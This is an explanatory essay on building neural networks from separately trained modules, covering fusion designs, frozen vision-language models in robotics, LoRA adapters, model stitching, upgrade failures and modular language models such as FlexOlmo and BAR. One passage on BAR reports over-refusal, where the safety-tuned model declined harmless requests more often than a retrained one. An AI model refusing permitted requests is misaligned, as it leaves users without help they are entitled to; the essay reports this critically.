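A single network can handle both images and text, without a separate visual module. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) compares two designs. In late fusion, a separate network called a vision encoder processes the images first, and its output goes into the network that handles text. In early fusion, one linear layer converts image patches into vectors, and a single network processes them together with the text.

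The researchers trained 457 models with 0.3 to 4 billion active weights on 250 million to 400 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule (6 FLOP per active weight per token), training runs in that range would take from about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ to about 10²² FLOP. Every model, including its vision encoder if it had one, started from random weights, so the main comparison tests whether a separate visual part is a good design. It does not measure how much a developer gains by reusing one that is already trained.

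Early fusion and late fusion reached about the same loss for the same training compute. In both, the loss fell roughly in proportion to C^(−0.049), where C is the training compute. Early fusion was slightly ahead among the smaller models, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. Early fusion also trained faster and used less memory. For a given amount of training compute, the best late-fusion model was trained on fewer tokens and had more weights, so it takes more compute to run.

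If the separate visual part has no advantage, the case for it depends on the training that reuse avoids. Shukor and colleagues acknowledge that systems made from pretrained parts learn from remarkably little data. They also suspect that parts trained only on images or only on text have biases that keep the combined system from fully using the connections between images and text. They measured the average loss on captions, plain text and documents that mix text with images, so the result may not hold for tasks like detecting objects or estimating depth.

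In another experiment relevant to where module boundaries should go, they turned the single network into a mixture of experts with a learned router. The experts came to specialise in images or text, mostly in the first and last layers, so some division of labour seems to help. This learned division worked better than assigning experts to images and text in advance.

### Why robots are harder

The clearest failure of a frozen module comes from robotics. Many robots now run on a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers usually build one by attaching a smaller network, called an action expert, to a vision-language model trained on images and text from the web. Freezing the vision-language model and training only the action expert would keep everything that model learned from the web.

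In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) tested a frozen vision-language model at Physical Intelligence, a robotics company. The robots had to put household items into a drawer and fold shirts. Performance was 0 per cent. The researchers attribute this to the model never having trained on robot data, which left its features without enough of what the action expert needed. This is an extreme case of the first cause that Yosinski and colleagues identified.

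Fine-tuning the whole system also caused problems, because the action expert starts with random weights and its gradients damage what the vision-language model has already learned. Robots trained this way often ignored their instructions. One, told to put a spoon in a bin, picked up a piece of rubbish instead. Kumar and colleagues had found a similar problem in image classifiers, where a randomly initialized head distorted the features in the layers below it.

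Driess and colleagues' solution, knowledge insulation, trains both parts at once and blocks the harmful gradients:

1. The vision-language model learns to predict the robot's movements as tokens, much as it predicts words. It also keeps training on ordinary images and text.
2. The action expert reads the vision-language model's activations and learns to output the same movements as continuous numbers. It does this by flow matching, which starts from random noise and turns it into a movement over a few steps.
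3. Gradients from the action expert stop at the boundary between the two networks.

The total loss is the sum of a token loss, which changes only the vision-language model, and a flow-matching loss, which changes only the action expert. Without step 1, the vision-language model would learn nothing about movement and would in effect be frozen again. After training, the robot takes its movements from the action expert because predicting them as tokens is too slow. An earlier model that did this needed about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement.

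This arrangement did best in the drawer task, where letting the gradients through made the robots worse at following instructions. In a table-clearing task, the company's earlier model π₀, which has no such barrier, needed 7.5 times as many training steps to perform about as well. The extra token training adds about 20 per cent to the compute, but the faster learning saves more than that. The lead was less certain on a public set of tabletop tasks, where the scores were 0.55 ± 0.09 against 0.49 ± 0.09 for π₀. Mixing ordinary images and text into the training also produced robots that followed instructions well in some tests, even without the barrier.

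A month later, NVIDIA seemed to reach the opposite conclusion with *GR00T N1.5* (2025), a model for humanoid robots whose vision-language model stays frozen during robot training and any later fine-tuning. When told to put one of two fruits on a plate, a robot followed the instruction in 93.3 per cent of trials, up from 46.6 per cent with the previous version. Its overall success rate rose from 43.3 to 83.0 per cent.

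The two results are compatible because NVIDIA prepared its module better before freezing it, tuning the vision-language model to locate objects from descriptions and to understand physical situations. NVIDIA also used trainable layers between the frozen model and the part that generates movements, which allowed the system to adapt the frozen model's features. The tasks differed too, and moving a piece of fruit is presumably easier than folding a shirt.

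Along with freezing, NVIDIA changed the training data and added a new training objective, so the jump from 46.6 to 93.3 per cent doesn't measure the effect of freezing either. In one place, NVIDIA credits the better instruction-following to freezing and a simpler connection between the visual and language parts. But in its closing discussion, it credits the improvements to the tuned vision-language model, the new objective and the synthetic data, and doesn't mention freezing.

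NVIDIA partly moved away from full freezing with *GR00T N1.6* (December 2025). It removed the four trainable layers that came after the vision-language model and instead trained the top four layers of the vision-language model. It also started from a vision-language model that had already been trained to predict a robot's next action, which is close to step 1 of knowledge insulation. For the newer GR00T 1.7, NVIDIA demonstrates a workflow that adapts the system after its main training while keeping the language model frozen.

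Both companies seem to have found that a robotics module has to learn something about physical action before it is ready to freeze. This matters for Tiplady's plan, which has separate components for vision and movement. A visual component trained only on web images might score very well on photographs but miss information needed to control a robot's hand. Its developers would have to discover this before freezing the weights.

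### Adapters as a middle course

An adapter changes what a frozen module computes, so it can recover some of the performance that freezing loses. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on programming and mathematics. Models trained with LoRA learned less of the new subject but kept more of their earlier abilities. After further training on 20 billion tokens of code, a fully fine-tuned model scored 0.545 on tests of earlier abilities, while one with a rank-256 LoRA scored 0.617. In the same comparison for mathematics, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.613 and 0.616.

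*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both fitted the new task equally well, which suggests that LoRA forgets less not only because it learns less. But LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning when the learning rate was high. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) also found a substantial drop in the model's original abilities with ordinary LoRA. Penalizing changes that would affect those abilities reduced this drop by about 4 percentage points, but a stronger penalty made the model learn the new task more slowly or less well.

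LoRA leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains an adapter that adds a term to each layer's output. Any forgetting comes from that term, so removing the adapter restores the old behaviour exactly. The model can still forget while an adapter is attached, so someone who shares one base model among many tasks needs to test each combination of model and adapter.

More recent work is more favourable to adapters. In *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, John Schulman and others at Thinking Machines Lab showed that LoRA can match full fine-tuning if the developer sets it up correctly. Besides the higher learning rate that LoRA needs, Thinking Machines Lab found three conditions:

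- The new data has to be small or medium in quantity, because a LoRA can store only so much information.
- The developer has to add LoRA to all the layers, including the feed-forward layers that hold most of a language model's weights. Adding it only to the attention layers isn't enough.
- Training batches can't be too large. LoRA suffers more from large batches than full fine-tuning does, and raising the rank doesn't help, because the difficulty comes from training a product of two matrices.

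The first condition is based on how much information the weights have to store. A leading language model has to store what it learns from tens of trillions of tokens, while later training usually covers a much narrower subject with far less data. Thinking Machines Lab considers it wasteful to use a terabit of weights for updates from a gigabit or a megabit of data.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and receives a reward for success, provides even less information. If the only signal is whether an answer was right, each attempt gives about one bit. A rank-1 LoRA for a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,192 weights, or about 131,000 bits at two bytes each. In principle, this LoRA could store the results of a hundred thousand attempts, and a model has many such matrices. Consistent with this, rank-1 LoRA has matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematical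 problems.

These conditions help explain why full fine-tuning learned more than LoRA from twenty billion tokens of code, which is a lot of new material for a LoRA. Ko found that freezing the bottom half of Llama 2's layers lost most of the gain in accuracy. This also supports the advice to adapt all the layers, although he didn't use LoRA in that experiment.

Adapters are therefore a good substitute for fine-tuning when a shared module already has most of the knowledge a task requires. They look less promising when the module lacks a whole kind of knowledge, as the vision-language model did in Driess and colleagues' robots. That study didn't test LoRA, so it is unclear how far an adapter could have raised the robots' performance above 0 per cent.

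## Can modules trained apart be joined, and later replaced?

In most of the systems so far, developers froze one module and then trained new layers to work with it. The requirement for standard components is harder to meet, because a developer should be able to connect two finished modules that were never trained together, and later replace one with a newer version without rebuilding the rest.

Two finished networks rarely fit together directly, even when they hold the same information, because each may express it in its own coordinates. Suppose network A describes an object with two activations, its size and its brightness, and one object gives h_A = (2, 1). A's head has the weights (3, 1), so it outputs 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. Network B has learned the same task, but its activations are A's rotated by 90 degrees:

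h_B = R h_A, where R turns (a, b) into (−b, a)

For the same object, B's features are h_B = (−1, 2). B's head has the rotated weights (−1, 3), so it also outputs 7. The two networks agree on every other object as well. But if a developer connects A's features to B's head, the output is −1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 1 instead of 7.

Multiplying A's features by R brings the output back to 7, so no information is missing. The mismatch arises because training does not favor one set of coordinates over another. In a real network, the nonlinear function in each layer rules out most exact rotations, but it always allows the activations to be reordered. A layer with only 10 activations has 3,628,800 equivalent orders, and many layers have thousands.

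A head trained on top of a frozen module learns to use that module's representation. To connect two modules that are already trained, a developer needs either a representation that both already use or a trained part that converts one module's representation into the other's.

### Text between modules

Many modules already use written language as a shared format. Speech translation is a good test of this format. In a cascade, a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a second model translates it. This approach competes with single models that translate speech directly.

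In *Hearing to Translate*, Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues (2025) tested 22 systems on 13 language pairs, using models with fewer than 32 billion weights. Twelve were cascades, which the researchers made by pairing each of four speech recognisers with each of three language models. Six were speech language models, which feed an audio network's activations into a language model and so need no transcript. The other four translated speech without a large language model. Developers often assemble speech language models from pretrained parts too, but they train the connection, so these models differ from cascades largely in passing activations rather than text between the parts.

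The cascades were the most reliable overall, but the two best speech language models, Voxtral and Qwen3-Omni, matched or beat them in several settings. These rankings depend on both the interface and the quality of the language model, so Papi and colleagues also compared Qwen3-Omni with cascades built on Qwen3, its underlying language model. The scores below come from an automatic measure of translation quality, and higher is better.

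| Test | Qwen3-Omni | Whisper + Qwen3 | Best cascade with Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLEURS, from English | 94.4 | 92.7 | 93.1 |
| FLEURS, into English | 93.5 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| CoVoST2, from English | 87.7 | 84.1 | 88.3 |
| CoVoST2, into English | 85.2 | 82.0 | 84.8 |
| EuroParl-ST, from English | 91.8 | 90.8 | 91.7 |
| EuroParl-ST, into English | 87.4 | 86.2 | 87.9 |
| WMT, from English | 66.3 | 65.0 | 65.0 |

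Qwen3-Omni beat the Whisper cascade on every test, by 1.0 to 3.6 points. Against the best cascade for each test, it never led by more than 1.4 points and it lost on two tests. The second comparison favours the cascades, because the last column uses three different recognisers and a developer would have to know in advance which one suits the job. Even so, passing everything through text seems to reduce performance only slightly here, and the cascades needed no joint training.

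The loss in performance is larger when the recogniser makes mistakes. In noisy recordings, recognisers often transcribed words that nobody had said, and the language models repeated or built on these errors because they had no access to the sound. All but one of the speech language models coped with noise at least as well as the cascades. On emotional speech, the cascades held up better than every speech language model except Qwen3-Omni, even though a transcript loses tone of voice.

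A text interface also makes it possible to trace a fault to one module. One test measured how much better a system handled male characters than female ones. Whichever recogniser came first, the gap was 25 to 27 points in cascades that used the language model Gemma 3 and 17 to 19 in those that used Aya, while those that used Tower+ did slightly better on female characters. A developer who wanted to close this gap could replace only the language model.

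### A trained bridge between frozen models

Text is slow to generate and can't hold everything in a module's activations. Bansal, Samanta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Augmented LLMs*, connected two frozen language models through their inner layers instead, with a method they called CALM. A large general model, the anchor, writes the output. A smaller specialist model processes the same text beside it, and a trained bridge carries the specialist's activations across in two steps:

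1. A projection matrix converts the specialist's vectors to the length that the anchor uses.
2. A cross-attention layer compares the anchor's vector for each token with the specialist's converted vectors and takes a weighted average of them, in which the closest matches count most.

The anchor then adds the result to its own activations and carries on:

H_new = H_anchor + cross(proj(H_specialist), H_anchor)

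The bridge draws on every fourth layer of the specialist. Each of its cross-attention layers has four square weight matrices as wide as the anchor's vectors, so an anchor with vectors of 4,096 numbers would need about 67 million weights at each connection.

In the clearest test, the specialist had memorised 25,000 short strings, each paired with a random whole number, and the anchor could do arithmetic. The task was to solve sums written with the strings instead of the numbers. Alone, the specialist scored 0.7 per cent and the anchor 0. Together they scored 84.3 per cent, although the bridge was trained on examples that covered only a fifth of the strings, so it must have been getting the values of the other strings from the specialist. The bridge also seems to have learned something about the sums, because the anchor alone scored only 73.7 per cent on sums with ordinary numbers.

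For more realistic tasks, the researchers trained specialists on rare languages and on computer code. They compared CALM with three alternatives: the same bridge attached to a specialist with random weights, a LoRA of equal size trained on the same data as the bridge, and an anchor trained further on the specialist's full data.

| Task | CALM | Random specialist | LoRA | Anchor trained further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
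| Translation into English, 192 languages | 60.5 | 58.8 | 59.2 | 62.1 |
| School mathematics, rare languages | 21.4 | 17.8 | 20.9 | 19.8 |
| School mathematics, common languages | 33.1 | 28.5 | 31.2 | 27.1 |
| Completing code (HumanEval) | 22.5 | 20.1 | 18.3 | 24.3 |
| Writing code from a description (MBPP) | 32.2 | 27.0 | 28.7 | 43.0 |
| Explaining code (CodeXGLUE) | 32.6 | 32.1 | 32.6 | 29.0 |

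Further training taught the anchor more about the specialist's subject than CALM did, but it did more damage to the anchor's other abilities, much as full fine-tuning did in the comparisons with LoRA. Bansal, Samanta and colleagues describe CALM's results on code as on a par with full fine-tuning, which is roughly true for HumanEval but hard to reconcile with the 11-point gap on MBPP.

They also argue that the random specialist shows that the gains come from the real specialist's knowledge. This holds for translation, where the real specialist improved results in 175 of the 192 languages and the random one in 43. It holds only partly for HumanEval, where the anchor alone scored 16.4, and adding the random specialist raised the score by 3.7 points, compared with 6.1 for the real one. The random column in Rusu and colleagues' game-playing networks had a similar effect.

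CALM shows that two finished models can be joined using fairly little data, since the bridge trained on about 5 per cent of the language data and 7 per cent of the code. But all the models belonged to Google's PaLM 2 family, so the experiments don't show how well the method joins models from different developers. Both models also have to process every token. Like SegDINO's decoder, the bridge depends on inner layers, so a new version of either model would probably need a new bridge.

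### What a stitching layer can prove

A stitching layer is about the simplest bridge there is. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, cut two finished image classifiers at the same depth and joined the lower part of one to the upper part of the other. (This is Yamini Bansal; the CALM paper is by Rachit Bansal.) They froze both parts and trained only a linear layer s between them:

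output = A_upper(s(B_lower(x)))

The stitching penalty is the increase in error compared with the original network A. If the two networks differed only by a rotation R, the stitching layer s could learn R and the penalty would be zero.

The penalty was at most about 3 percentage points at any depth when the two networks had the same design but different random starting weights. It was at most about 5 points when one network had learned from labelled images and the other had learned without labels. The penalty was high when the lower part was untrained, especially at deeper cuts, so the linear layer alone doesn't explain the small penalties between trained networks.

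Some stitched networks improved on the original. Lower layers trained on 25,000 images raised the accuracy of a network trained on 10,000. Layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but the reverse didn't work. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak conclude that better layers can be plugged in without retraining the whole network, which is close to what a market in standard components would need. Their experiments covered only vision, mostly with pairs of networks of the same design.

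Networks that can be stitched together may not work in the same way. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) stitched small image networks at unequal depths, feeding a late layer of one into an early layer of another, and still got high accuracy even when the layers were far apart. An early layer and a late layer presumably do different work, so the stitch can't simply have been matching layers with the same function. The researchers hypothesize that it produces some other pattern of activations that happens to lead to the right answers.

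Suppose, in an extreme case, that the lower network has already classified the image as a cat or a dog and outputs only +1 or −1, while the upper network was trained on information about ears and fur. A linear stitch can turn +1 into a fixed pattern that the upper network classifies as a cat, and −1 into one that it classifies as a dog. Accuracy is perfect, but the upper network receives no information about ears or fur from the image. A head attached later to recognise pointed ears will therefore fail.

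Successful stitching therefore shows that one module's output contains enough information, in a usable form, for the other to do the tested task. It doesn't show how either module computes its result or that the connection will work for another task.

### Upgrades that make a system worse

Replacing a module can break a system in two ways, one simple and one harder to fix. In the simple case, the neighbouring module has learned to compensate for a fault in the old one. For example, if a distance sensor always measures 2 metres too long, the module after it learns to subtract 2. If an upgrade then makes the sensor exact, every final answer will be 2 metres too short until someone retrains the second module.

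Even when a module improves by its own measure and developers retrain everything that depends on it, one of the dependent modules can get worse. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) call this a self-defeating improvement.

| Object | True distance (m) | Old estimate (m) | New estimate (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Bicycle | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Car | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Lorry | 50 | 60 | 50 |

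The new distance module reduces the average error from 5 metres to 0.5. The braking module could make all four decisions correctly with the old estimates, but with the new ones it can't distinguish the pedestrian from the bicycle, so any rule it learns will be wrong about one of them. The distance module's developers had optimised average error, but the car needed precision at close range.

Besides a mismatch of goals, an upgrade can fail because the next module is too simple to extract what it needs from the new output, or has too few training examples to learn how, even though the output contains everything it needs. A system in which two modules feed a third can also fail if an upgrade makes the first behave exactly like the second, because the third then no longer benefits from the two making different mistakes. Wu and colleagues also report self-defeating improvements in a realistic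 system for detecting cars and pedestrians. They acknowledge that better modules often improve the whole system, though this is not guaranteed.

In ordinary software, a specification sets out what a module must do, so programmers can improve its internal code without disrupting the modules connected to it. A trained network has no such specification, so the modules connected to it may depend on any regularity in its output, including some that its developers never noticed.

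The recogniser in a speech cascade is easy to replace because it passes text to the language model, but the replacement can improve performance on one test and reduce it on another. With Aya as the language model, replacing the recogniser Whisper with Seamless raised the score for translation from English on CoVoST2 from 84.5 to 88.9. On the WMT test, which uses longer clips from online videos with background noise, the same replacement lowered the score from 66.2 to 36.6.

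Upgrades went better in the stitching experiments, where stronger lower layers improved weaker networks. Both networks in those experiments had trained on the same classification task, so they probably needed the same details from the input. A component with thousands of users, as Tiplady imagined, would serve many different purposes, and an upgrade that improved it for most of those purposes could easily make it worse for a few.

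### Apple's adapters

Apple ran into the replacement problem on a large scale. Its devices contain a language model that app developers can use, and *Foundation Models adapter training* describes a toolkit for adding skills to it with LoRA. Apple recommends 100 to 1,000 examples for a basic task and at least 5,000 for a complex one. Each adapter takes up about 160 megabytes.

An adapter works with only one version of the base model. Each toolkit version contains the model weights for a particular range of operating systems, so developers whose users have different systems must train an adapter with each toolkit version they need. An app that uses three adapters would need six to support two base models, or about 960 megabytes in total. Apple advises developers to keep the adapters on a server so that each person downloads only what fits their base model. Developers also need a standard way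 to evaluate their adapters on each new model version, and this evaluation may take more work than the training.

The rotation example shows why an old adapter fails. Suppose one row of LoRA's matrix A is (1, 0), which picks out an object's size. The row gives 2, the correct size, when applied to network A's features (2, 1). If an update changes the base model's coordinates to those of network B, the same row gives −1 for the same object. The adapter then computes its correction from the wrong value and adds it in the old coordinates.

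In this idealised case, an exact repair is possible. If the rotation R converts a layer's old inputs to the new ones and S does the same for its outputs, BA becomes S B A Rᵀ, where Rᵀ undoes R. A developer could estimate R and S by running both base models on the same text, much like training a stitching layer. But a new base model is rarely the old one in different coordinates. It may have more layers, or represent separately things that the old model combined, and then no conversion can be exact. A conversion that works well on the sample text may also fail on other text, for the reason Hernandez and colleagues give.

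Retraining the adapter is more dependable if the developer still has the training data. If not, the developer can train a new adapter to imitate answers generated by the old model and adapter, but it will tend to copy their mistakes too.

Apple has since ended the arrangement. Version 26.0.0 of the toolkit is the last, and it doesn't work with version 27 or later of Apple's operating systems. When a developer asked for an update in *Adapter Training Toolkit*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, the reply was that adapters are no longer supported as of version 27. It gave no reason, so the cost of retraining may or may not have played a part. Developers who had built on the inner layers of Apple's model lost that work when Apple ended support.

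Apple had already advised developers to try prompts and tool calls before training an adapter. A tool call is a model output that makes another program return information or take an action. Both prompts and tool calls pass text, so they don't depend on the model's coordinates. Developers can try an old prompt on a new base model immediately, though the model may respond differently, whereas an adapter made for the old weights is useless until somebody converts or retrains it.

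### What a fixed interface costs

The owner of a shared module can protect its users by keeping its outputs stable. One way is to train the new version with a penalty for moving away from the old outputs:

L_total = L_new + λ‖h_new − h_old‖²

A large λ keeps existing heads working because the new outputs stay close to the ones the heads were trained on. It also stops the module from correcting its old mistakes, since any correction changes the output. A small λ allows corrections but breaks more heads. In the braking example, a strong penalty would have kept the pedestrian and the bicycle apart, but it would also have kept the 10-metre errors for the car and the lorry.

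Another way is to add new outputs and leave the old ones unchanged. If a visual module gives the size and brightness of an object, a later version could give its distance as a third number. Old heads would not use the new number and would behave exactly as before, so only developers who retrain would benefit. After several versions, though, the module has to keep computing old outputs for the older heads, even if newer heads no longer use them.

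Text gives the owner the most freedom, because a module can change completely on the inside as long as it still produces sensible sentences. But much visual detail, such as the exact position of every edge, is hard to put into words, and a robot needs that detail to grasp something. The sight and movement components in Tiplady's plan would probably have to exchange activations, which makes modules most dependent on each other. If the weights are also hard-wired into a chip, the module can't be updated at all, so upgrades can't disrupt the modules connected to it, but its mistakes can't be fixed either.

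## Can a large language model be built from separately trained parts?

Developers can build a language model from separately trained parts if every part starts from the same base model and stays close to it. Copies of one model start with identical weights, so at first they represent information in the same way. They drift apart as they are trained on different data, and much of the work on these methods aims to limit that drift.

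In the basic recipe, developers copy a base model, train each copy on one domain (such as mathematics or code), and combine the copies as experts under a router. Usually only the feed-forward networks, which process each token separately, become experts, and the whole system shares the attention layers.

### Branch-Train-Merge and Branch-Train-MiX

Branch-Train-Merge (2022) had no trained router. As Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FLEXOLMO*, describe it, the method runs the trained copies side by side and averages their predictions:

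p(next token) = w₁p₁(next token) + … + w_n p_n(next token)

The weights w depend on how well each copy predicted the text so far. If the maths copy assigned that text three times the probability the code copy did, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The copies need no further training, but every copy in the average has to run in full.

Branch-Train-MiX (2024) combines the copies into one network. It uses their feed-forward networks as the experts and averages their other weights, including the attention layers. Developers then train the whole network on data from all the domains, which helps the parts work together but requires someone to have access to all the data at once.

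### FlexOlmo's frozen public expert

Researchers at the non-profit research institute Ai2 and several universities designed FlexOlmo for organisations that can't share their data, such as hospitals. Each organisation receives a public model of 7 billion weights and turns it into a mixture of two experts, both copied from the public model's feed-forward networks. It freezes one expert and the attention layers, and trains the other expert on its private data.

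The frozen public expert keeps the new experts compatible. Each new expert is trained in a network that also uses the public expert, so experts from different organisations all adapt to that expert and to the same attention layers.

The router is also made from separate pieces. It gives expert i a score for each token,

score_i = r_i · x + b_i

where x is the token's vector of activations, r_i is a row of weights belonging to that expert, and b_i is a fixed number. The public expert has a row too. Building the router takes three steps:

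1. The organisation runs sample documents through an existing network that turns each document into a vector. The average of these vectors is the starting value of r_i.
2. It trains r_i together with the expert, while the public expert's row stays frozen.
3. Whoever assembles the full model stacks the rows. Removing an expert later only requires deleting its row and its weights.

Each row was trained only against the public expert's row, so the router was never trained to choose between, say, the maths expert and the code expert. Shi and colleagues give every new expert a negative b_i, so the router selects it only when its score is clearly higher. They can also train the router briefly on public text that resembles the private data.

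FlexOlmo with experts for maths, code and educational text averaged 47.8 on 24 tasks, compared with 43.4 for Branch-Train-Merge and 36.9 for the public model alone. Branch-Train-MiX scored 40.0, but the researchers restricted its last training stage to public data, so this isn't a fair test of how well it works when the data can be pooled. A version of FlexOlmo whose experts trained without the frozen public expert scored 38.8, only 1.9 points above the public model.

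Shi and colleagues also trained an ordinary mixture of experts on the combined data. With the same training compute as FlexOlmo, it could cover only half the data and scored 46.3. With twice the compute, it covered all the data and scored 51.5. Keeping the data separate therefore didn't lower the score for a given amount of compute, but it did for a given amount of data.

The full FlexOlmo has eight experts and 37 billion weights, of which 20 billion run for each token. It averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. (The paper's headline figure is an average relative gain of 41 per cent, but these two averages differ by 24 per cent.)

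### BAR: separate experts for later training

FlexOlmo's experts learn by continuing to predict text. A finished chatbot also needs post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse dangerous requests. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) reports that FlexOlmo's method fails at this stage. With all the shared layers frozen, reinforcement learning on maths did not increase the reward.

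Their method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), starts from a finished 7-billion-weight chat model and adds experts for maths, code, tool use and safety. As in FlexOlmo, each new expert trains beside a frozen one, here called the anchor, which preserves the feed-forward networks of the chat model. The new expert starts from an earlier version of those networks, taken before post-training, so that it doesn't begin with the chat model's habits. Training has up to three stages, and each stage unfreezes more of the shared weights:

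1. In mid-training, the expert learns from up to 50 billion tokens of text in its domain. All the shared layers stay frozen.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from examples of good answers. The layers that turn tokens into vectors, and vectors back into tokens, now train too, because some domains need new tokens. The tool-use expert scored 46.4 on its own test with these layers unfrozen and 20.3 with them frozen.
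3. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and a program checks its answers. All the shared weights train, including attention, and only the anchor stays frozen.

The maths and code experts go through all three stages, while the tool-use and safety experts need only the second. In that stage, Morrison and colleagues mix general examples into each expert's data, because experts trained only on their own domain lost other abilities. The maths expert scored 15.7 on chat without the general examples and 40.9 with them.

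After training, the experts' shared weights no longer match, so BAR averages them. Suppose an attention weight starts at 0.50, and reinforcement learning moves it to 0.58 in the maths run and 0.54 in the code run. The tool-use and safety runs never change attention, so their copies stay at 0.50. The average of the four is 0.53, which keeps less than half of the maths run's change.

Finally, the researchers train a new router on 5 per cent of the fine-tuning examples from all the domains, with everything else frozen. The averaging did little damage. The combined model scored 56.2 on maths, compared with 55.8 for the maths expert before the merger, and its scores on code, tool use and safety were each less than a point below those of the corresponding experts.

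The table compares BAR with other ways of adding the same four domains. The overall score is the average of seven categories, five of which appear here.

| Method | Overall | Maths | Code | Tool use | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| Full retraining, including mid-training | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 | 43.2 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 |
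| Retraining with post-training only | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 | 43.9 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 | 36.4 |
| Continued post-training | 45.3 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 | 38.8 |
| Averaging whole models, no mid-training | 36.9 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 19.7 | 78.5 | 42.6 |
| Averaging whole models after mid-training | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 | 5.9 |

In the last row, mid-training made the copies so different from one another that averaging all their weights produced a model that barely worked. BAR averages only the shared weights, which stay frozen during mid-training.

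BAR outperforms retraining with post-training only, but this lead is hard to interpret because BAR's maths and code experts had mid-training and the retrained model did not. Full retraining is the better comparison, and it beats BAR by 1.4 points overall and by almost 10 on code. But it requires the original checkpoint from before mid-training and all the mid-training data, which outside developers rarely have.

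Morrison and colleagues argue that separate training also protects safety, since reinforcement learning on maths and code can't erode what a separate safety expert has learned. BAR has the higher safety score, but this may be partly because it refuses more often. On a test of whether a model answers harmless requests, BAR scored 88.0, compared with 98.8 for the model retrained with post-training only.

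### Replacing one expert

BAR's best feature is probably that upgrading one expert affects only its own domain. When Morrison and colleagues replaced the code expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning, the combined model's code score rose from 33.4 to 49.9. Adding reinforcement learning to the maths expert raised the maths score from 43.2 to 56.2. In each case they retrained only that expert and the router, and no other category's score fell by more than half a point.

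This is a much better result than the self-defeating upgrades that Wu and colleagues described, perhaps because the experts run in parallel instead of one feeding the next. The experts aren't fully independent, though, because an upgrade that includes reinforcement learning changes the averaged attention layers, which all the experts use. Category averages can also hide changes within a category. As the code, tool-use and safety experts were added to the maths expert, the maths average barely moved, but the score on competition problems fell from 40.0 to 31.6 and the score on school problems rose from 75.8 to 80.8.

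The anchor is much harder to replace, because every expert currently has to be retrained for a new base model. Apple's developers had the same problem with their adapters. A BAR or FlexOlmo expert can be reused in many combinations, but only with the base model it was trained on.

### What modular training saves, and what it adds

Suppose new domains arrive one at a time, and training on one domain's data costs one unit. A developer who retrains on everything at each arrival pays 1 unit for the first domain, 2 for the second, and so on:

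1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

With separate experts, the developer trains each domain once, so n domains take n units of training, plus a little for the router. This total grows in proportion to the number of domains, while the total for retraining a single model on all its domains each time one is added grows with the square of that number.

The modular model also grows with each added domain. *FlexMoRE* (Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), which describes a version of FlexOlmo with smaller experts, reports 4.33 billion weights in each full-size expert. This leaves about 3 billion in the shared layers, so a model with n domains and one public expert or anchor has roughly 3 + 4.33(n + 1) billion weights, while a retrained model stays at 7.3 billion.

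| Domains added | Training units, full retraining each time | Training units, separate experts | Weights stored with separate experts (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 11.6 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 16.0 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 29.0 |
| 10 | 55 | 10 | 50.6 |

The saving of 10 units for five domains is the best case for modular training. With BAR, each expert takes more than one unit to train because it trains beside a frozen anchor. The anchor and the frozen shared layers have trainable weights below them, so they take 4 FLOP per weight per token, while the expert takes 6. Mid-training takes about 55 billion FLOP per token, 26 per cent more than the 44 billion for an ordinary 7.3-billion-weight model. Five experts therefore take about 6.3 units.

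The timing matters even more. If all five domains arrived together, one full retraining would take 5 units, less than 6.3. A developer who retrained after the second domain and again after the fifth would use 7. Modular training saves a lot only when domains arrive or change often and users can't wait for the next full retraining.

The larger, five-domain model also takes more compute to run, about 43 billion more FLOP per token than a retrained model when all its experts are active. If each domain has 50 billion training tokens, the extra compute cancels out what was saved in training once the model has processed roughly 440 billion tokens.

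Running only some of the experts would help, but this didn't work well for BAR. Its five-expert model, which has about 25 billion weights, scored 48.2 with four experts active for each token but only 36.8 with three. FlexOlmo did better, since its performance levelled off at four active experts out of eight. BAR also compares less favourably with full retraining once size is considered, because the retrained model scored higher with less than a third of the weights.

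### Smaller experts and experts without fixed domains

FlexMoRE reduces the number of weights. It comes from the University of Southern Denmark and the company Ordbogen, which wanted models that could run on ordinary hardware. For each weight matrix in a finished FlexOlmo expert, Pirchert and colleagues subtracted the public expert's matrix and approximated the difference with a LoRA:

W_expert ≈ W_public + BA

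The approximation keeps only the strongest patterns in the difference, and its rank is the number of patterns it keeps. In the best model, the maths expert kept rank 2,048, while the news expert needed only rank 1, which cut it from 4.33 billion weights to about 1.5 million. Experts generally needed higher ranks for tests that depend on reasoning than for tests of knowledge.

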